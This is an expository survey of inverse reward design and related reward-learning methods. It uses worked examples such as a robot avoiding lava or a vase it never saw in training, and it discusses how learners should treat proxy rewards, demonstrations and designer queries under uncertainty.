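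"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, and her reward doesn't account for it. When the robot later meets lava, its reward there is arbitrary, so it may drive straight in. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map Alice tested, so her leaving lava out is not evidence that she doesn't mind it.

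Taking a proxy reward literally becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

### How likely a designer is to write a given proxy

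IRD assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by her true reward. Write w̃ for the proxy's weights, w for the true weights, and φ̃ for the average features of the paths a robot takes in training when it follows the proxy. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

The number β measures how good a designer she is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict the robot's paths with the exponential model of 2008.

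Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over four cells of dirt and the other over two cells of grass, and Alice's proxy sends the robot over the dirt. If she dislikes grass, the reward might be −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell, so the dirt route totals −4 and the grass route −6. If she doesn't mind grass, the reward is −1 for every cell, and the totals are −4 and −2.

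With β equal to 1, the exponential above is e⁻⁴ under both hypotheses, so the learner can distinguish them only by also accounting for how well other proxies would have done. Suppose half of all possible proxies lead to each route. The probability that Alice picks one that leads to the dirt is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88, if she dislikes grass, and e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²), or 0.12, if she doesn't mind it. Her proxy therefore raises a 50% prior that she dislikes grass to 88%.

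### A total that nobody can compute

The denominators in this example are sums over all the proxies Alice could have written. With fifty features and three possible weights for each, there are 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) proxies, and finding φ̃ for each one requires solving a planning problem.

Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. Every Bayesian posterior has a normalising constant, a sum over all hypotheses, which cancels in common sampling methods because they only compare two hypotheses at a time. The total over proxies does not cancel, because it differs from one hypothesis to the next.

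Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the total in two ways. Sample-Z draws a limited number of proxies, plans with each, and adds up the exponentials. They found that it helped to include the hypothesis w itself among the proxies. A small sample might otherwise contain no proxy that does well under w, and the total would then be too small, which makes w look too probable. Their printed formula is

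Ẑ(w) = w · φ_w + Σ exp(β w · φᵢ)

where φ_w and φᵢ are the features that result from optimising w and the sampled proxies. The first term lacks an exponential and should almost certainly be exp(β w · φ_w). As printed, it would add −4 to some small positive numbers in the grass example and give Alice's choice a negative probability. It would also break a property that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the exact posterior, that adding a constant to a feature on every path changes nothing. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use a similar sampled total in which every term has its exponential.

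MaxEnt-Z replaces the total over proxies with a total over paths, raised to the power β:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / (Σ exp(w · φ(τ)))^β

The sum in the denominator is the partition function Z(w) from MaxEnt IRL. Apart from the prior, the log of the right-hand side is

β [w · φ̃ − ln Z(w)]

The bracketed expression is the average log-likelihood that MaxEnt IRL maximises, with φ̃ in place of the demonstrator's average features. Multiplying it by β gives the log-likelihood of β demonstrations. So MaxEnt-Z amounts to running the robot on the proxy in the training environment, then applying MaxEnt IRL as if the robot's average features came from β human demonstrations. More trust in the designer means a larger β, and so more assumed demonstrations.

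Inverse reward design is useful only because it keeps the alternative weights that fit about as well as the best ones. The gradient is β(φ̃ − μ(w)), which is zero when w equals the proxy, because φ̃ is then the model's own average μ(w). Maximum likelihood alone would therefore return the proxy, or other weights that behave identically in training.

### Lava that nobody met in training

Suppose MaxEnt IRL learns from human demonstrations of the task on Alice's lava-free map. No path on the map crosses lava, so the demonstrated lava count and the model's expected count are both zero, whatever the weights. The gradient for the lava weight is the difference between these counts, so the weight stays at its initial value, which is usually zero.

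In IRD, the lava weight drops out of the likelihood in the same way, because every proxy produces lava-free behaviour. The posterior for that weight is therefore as wide as the prior, provided the prior treats the weights as independent.

This uncertainty comes from keeping a posterior, not from using proxies instead of demonstrations. A Bayesian MaxEnt learner with real demonstrations would be just as uncertain about lava. Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot safe because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, maximising expected reward under a posterior is the same as planning with the posterior's average weights.

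Suppose the prior allows any lava weight from −10 to 10, and the learner has found that each dirt cell has a reward of −1. On a new map, the robot can cross one dirt cell and one lava cell, or take a detour over four dirt cells.

| Learner and planner | Lava weight used | Lava route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt IRL, best-fitting weights | 0 | −1 | −4 | Lava |
| Proxy taken literally | 0 | −1 | −4 | Lava |
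| Posterior from demonstrations or proxy, average case | 0 | −1 | −4 | Lava |
| Posterior from demonstrations or proxy, worst case | −10 | −11 | −4 | Detour |

Only the combination of a posterior and a cautious planner avoids the lava, and it does so with either kind of evidence.

### Two sensors that always agree

A robot may have two sensors, A and B, for recognising a target. If they always agree in training, only the sum of their weights affects behaviour there. Suppose the evidence fixes that sum at 2. A MaxEnt learner that starts both weights at zero ends with each at 1, because the gradient is the same for both. Alice's proxy reward might instead give A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 2.

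Now the robot meets a false target that only sensor B registers. The false target is one step away, the real target is four steps away, and each step subtracts 0.5 from the reward. With the split weights, the false target yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the real one yields 2 − 2 = 0, so the robot heads for the false one. Under Alice's literal proxy, the false target yields even more, 1.5.

A posterior includes every way of dividing the total weight of 2 between the sensors. If neither weight can be negative, the false target could be worth as little as −0.5, while the real one is worth 0 under every division. A worst-case planner therefore goes to the real target. A planner that used the average weights would again use 1 and 1, and would choose the false target.

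### A flower bed that the designer forgot

The kind of evidence matters when a hazard is present in training but the designer overlooks it. Suppose two equally long routes lead to the target, and one crosses a flower bed. Alice, the designer, writes a proxy reward that counts only steps, so the robot crosses the flowers half the time, and she doesn't notice.

People asked to demonstrate the task would mostly walk around the flower bed, even if nobody mentioned flowers. If they cross it on one trip in ten, the MaxEnt weight on crossing is −ln 9, or about −2.2.

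The proxy, by contrast, suggests that Alice is indifferent to the flowers. With β equal to 10, MaxEnt-Z treats the proxy as ten demonstrations, half of them through the flowers. These demonstrations are 165 times as probable if her weight on flowers is zero as if it is −2.2. A cautious planner gives little protection because the posterior is concentrated on the wrong weights. The error grows as the robot assumes Alice is a more reliable designer.

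If the route through the flowers had been longer, a robot following the proxy reward would have avoided them by luck. IRD would then rule out that Alice strongly wants the flowers trampled, but it would not determine how much she minds.

Demonstrations aren't always the better evidence, though. Ratner and colleagues note that a person may recognise good behaviour in a complicated situation without being able to demonstrate it.

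### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and targets. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test map. They compared a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that planned for the worst case under a Sample-Z or MaxEnt-Z posterior. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

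In two simple versions, the robot had either a separate feature for each terrain or two sensors whose readings matched in training but differed on lava. The experimenters drew the proxies at random. The IRD robots reliably avoided the lava and the deceptive cells.

In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature and instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain. In one of these versions, the experimenters fitted a linear proxy directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and aiming for a reward of 1 for a target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Dirt, grass and targets vary along only some of the 50 dimensions, so training leaves many combinations of weights undetermined. Lava differs from the familiar terrains along those combinations, so its value varies widely across the posterior and a cautious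 robot avoids it. The results followed essentially the same pattern as in the simple versions.

The other hard version first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, then applied the proxy to that label. All methods did much worse. A route past several lava cells has a fair chance of including one that the classifier mistakes for a target, and the inference has to account for the classifier as well as the weights.

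These results support combining uncertainty with caution more than they support treating proxy rewards as evidence. The MaxEnt-Z robot was a MaxEnt learner with a posterior and a cautious planner. No robot learned from human demonstrations, and the designer was simulated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner by comparing several on the feature sets from the two simple versions, which may have inflated the results on those versions.

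The planner in "Inverse Reward Design" assumed the worst-case weights separately at each step, so it could use different weights for different cells. This worked better than choosing one worst-case set of weights for the whole path, because a limited sample may contain no set that gives every terrain a low reward.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer sets all of one option's features to zero, that option scores zero under every reward hypothesis. The robot then sticks with it unless an alternative is better under every hypothesis, because any other alternative has a negative worst case. Using the average features from training as the zero point makes the robot default to behaving as it did in training. This choice performed best, probably because the test maps usually allowed a similar path.

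This makes the robot too cautious when something new is good. If a pot of gold never appeared in training, its reward is as uncertain as that of lava, so the robot avoids both. The posterior must also include a reward function close to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those amounts would be unlikely to express Alice's preferences.

### Asking the designer

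Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) does this by asking her to choose between small sets of reward functions.

In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. She starts with a penalty on price, sees the assistant choose a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty on stops. The assistant then correctly picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight, so she considers the job done. Her proxy has no penalty for night flights, and ordinary IRD learns only that the $7 flight was the best available.

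Active IRD instead offers her two deliberately incomplete rewards, one that leads to a $6 night flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $8 flight, so if the flights are otherwise alike, she values avoiding the night flight at more than $2.

A designer can reveal much more by comparing inferior options than by only naming the best one. With ten proxies that lead to different behaviour, a perfect designer's single choice has ten possible outcomes, but a series of pairwise choices can reveal the full ranking, out of 3,628,800 possible rankings. In simulations with 20 features, small queries led to better choices in new environments than full IRD after as few as five answers. Active IRD could infer a true reward in which features interact, even from queries about simple weighted sums. When the model wrongly restricted the true reward to weighted sums as well, its uncertainty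 became low but it performed badly.

All the answers came from simulated designers who followed the assumed noise model. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no query can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so the lava in Alice's example remains a problem.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this by letting the robot propose new environments. The robot chooses the environment expected to reveal most about the true reward, and the designer revises the proxy reward until it works there. When 14 robotics experts designed rewards this way for a simulated driving task, their cars committed fewer violations, such as colliding or leaving the road, than when the experts used random environments or ones crowded with cars and obstacles. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, with only two other cars on the road.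 However, the robot can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so the method helps with lava only if the simulator includes it.

Ratner and colleagues give the best evidence that the IRD model works with real designers. Participants wrote a separate proxy reward for each environment, and the learner multiplied the likelihoods to find a common reward. Writing separate proxies took 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments at once, and the resulting reward lost 70% less value in new environments. The benefit was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features. However, participants were reproducing behaviour that the experimenters had shown them, so the studies measured how well people can express a given goal and did not test designers who forget part of their own goal.

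### What an unbroken vase reveals

The state of the world may also contain evidence of a preference that someone forgot to specify. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, infer preferences from the state of a room when the robot arrives, reasoning that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, whoever lives there has probably been avoiding it.

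Suppose one of three equally good routes through the room would break the vase. A person who doesn't care about the vase takes a safe route on two trips in three, while a person who cares always takes one. The vase is therefore 58 times as likely to survive ten trips if the person cares about it.

The learner assumes that the person followed the MCE policy. It doesn't see her path, so the probability of the final state is a sum over all the paths that could have led there:

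P(state | w) = Σ P(path | w)

The gradient is an average of the MCE IRL gradients for those paths, each weighted by that path's probability given the final state. Shah and colleagues then add the inferred reward to the one the designer specified. They compare this with two methods that penalise side effects without inferring preferences. One penalises any change in the features, and the other penalises any loss of reachable states.

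| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on changes | Penalty on lost states | Inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples, with no specified reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up batteries to keep a train running | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
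| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalty on changes made the robot break the train immediately to stop it from moving. Inference from the state did better because it could distinguish changes people want from changes they don't.

The distant vase is the exception because the person would never have gone near it, so it is equally likely to be intact whether or not she cares about it. The learner gives it a weight near zero, and the robot breaks it. Demonstrations would have the same gap, because they would reveal almost nothing about a hazard that nobody would approach anyway. When the learner isn't given the person's starting point, its inference also covers starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase, and the robot leaves it intact.

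The method also depends on how long the person is assumed to have been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest that she wants apples if she has had a few minutes, but that she hardly cares about them if she has had a whole day. Shah and colleagues add that the learner wouldn't infer preferences for things people didn't bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

These tests used small grids with known dynamics and hand-written features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the features with learned ones and trained networks to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. Its algorithm reproduced particular skills in MuJoCo from a single state generated by a skilled policy.

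### Demonstrations and proxies as noisy choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula covers all these kinds of evidence. A person chooses an option c from a set, each option stands for one or more paths, and better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | w) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the paths that c stands for)

| Evidence | Options | Paths an option stands for |
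|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All possible paths | The path itself |
| Proxy reward | All possible proxies | What the robot does under that proxy |
| State of the world | All possible states | Histories that end in that state |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off or leave it on | Stopping there or carrying on |

Some methods, including the one that learns from the state of the world, need slight changes to fit the formula. The formula gives a simple test of what can be learned from evidence. If a feature has the same average value under every option, it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and cancels, so its weight can't be learned from that choice. When the training map has no lava, the lava feature cancels for both demonstrations and proxies.

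The test also shows where the flower bed error comes from. The learner assumed that Alice chose from all possible proxies, including some that penalise crossing flowers. If flowers never occurred to her, her real options were proxies that count only steps, and every one of them sends the robot through the flowers half the time. With those options, the flower weight cancels and the learner stays uncertain. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that has to guess the option set can guess wrong and make worse inferences as a result.

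A common formula also makes it easy to combine evidence by multiplying likelihoods, but the result is unreliable when one of the models is wrong. Ten real demonstrations with one flower crossing and ten imaginary ones with five crossings make six in twenty, which gives a weight of −0.85. That is far from the −2.2 given by the real demonstrations alone, yet the learner is more confident than with either source alone. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) argues that conflicting sources should make a learner less certain. Its method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, uses a broader distribution over rewards when the sources disagree. In a toy environment, the method balanced caution and use of the evidence well.

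### Features that demonstrators neglect

Demonstrators can overlook things too. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances, even though she wants the arm to stay away from the laptop. MaxEnt IRL then gives distance from the laptop little weight. A Bayesian version would do the same and, with enough demonstrations, would have little uncertainty about that weight, because the laptop, unlike the lava, was present and the demonstrator seemed indifferent to it.

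Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own level of attention:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

The demonstrator's attention to a feature and the weight they give it are confounded in the same way as noise and the scale of the reward, so we can't tell from any number of such demonstrations whether the demonstrator overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it.

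The robot therefore looks for features it may need to ask about. People keep a feature they are attending to within a narrow range, so a large variance across demonstrations suggests that they were not attending to it. The robot uses simulated demonstrators to estimate how much variance to expect with and without attention, and a language model to remove features irrelevant to the task. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When fitting the reward, it sets attention high for that feature in the new demonstrations and for the other features in the old ones.

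In simulation, this recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. In a study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave extra demonstrations after an explanation, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or with no guidance. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with explanations and worsened by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions.

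This small gain came mostly from how the learner weighted the data. Without the attention levels, the explained demonstrations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the attention levels in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Explanations are still useful because they justify the weighting. Without them, the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. The explanations didn't significantly reduce workload, and participants were as likely to prefer watching the robot first.

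*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, asks people to compare two paths instead of demonstrating again. The learner keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero, and discards its conclusions about neglected ones. It is then as uncertain about a neglected laptop as IRD is about lava, so the most informative questions are about the laptop.

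In simulation, after five questions, rewards learned with this prior scored 13% higher on average than those from standard preference learning, and 31% higher in the best case. In a study with 12 people, both the prior and an explanation of what to attend to significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The experimenters told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test the detection step.

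Explanations had a drawback when the simulated robot asked many questions. People who consider only the laptop don't show how they would weigh it against keeping the cup level, and when one feature was neglected, the learned reward eventually got worse. Both studies also started with a list of candidate features, so the robot could not have asked about a hazard missing from that list.
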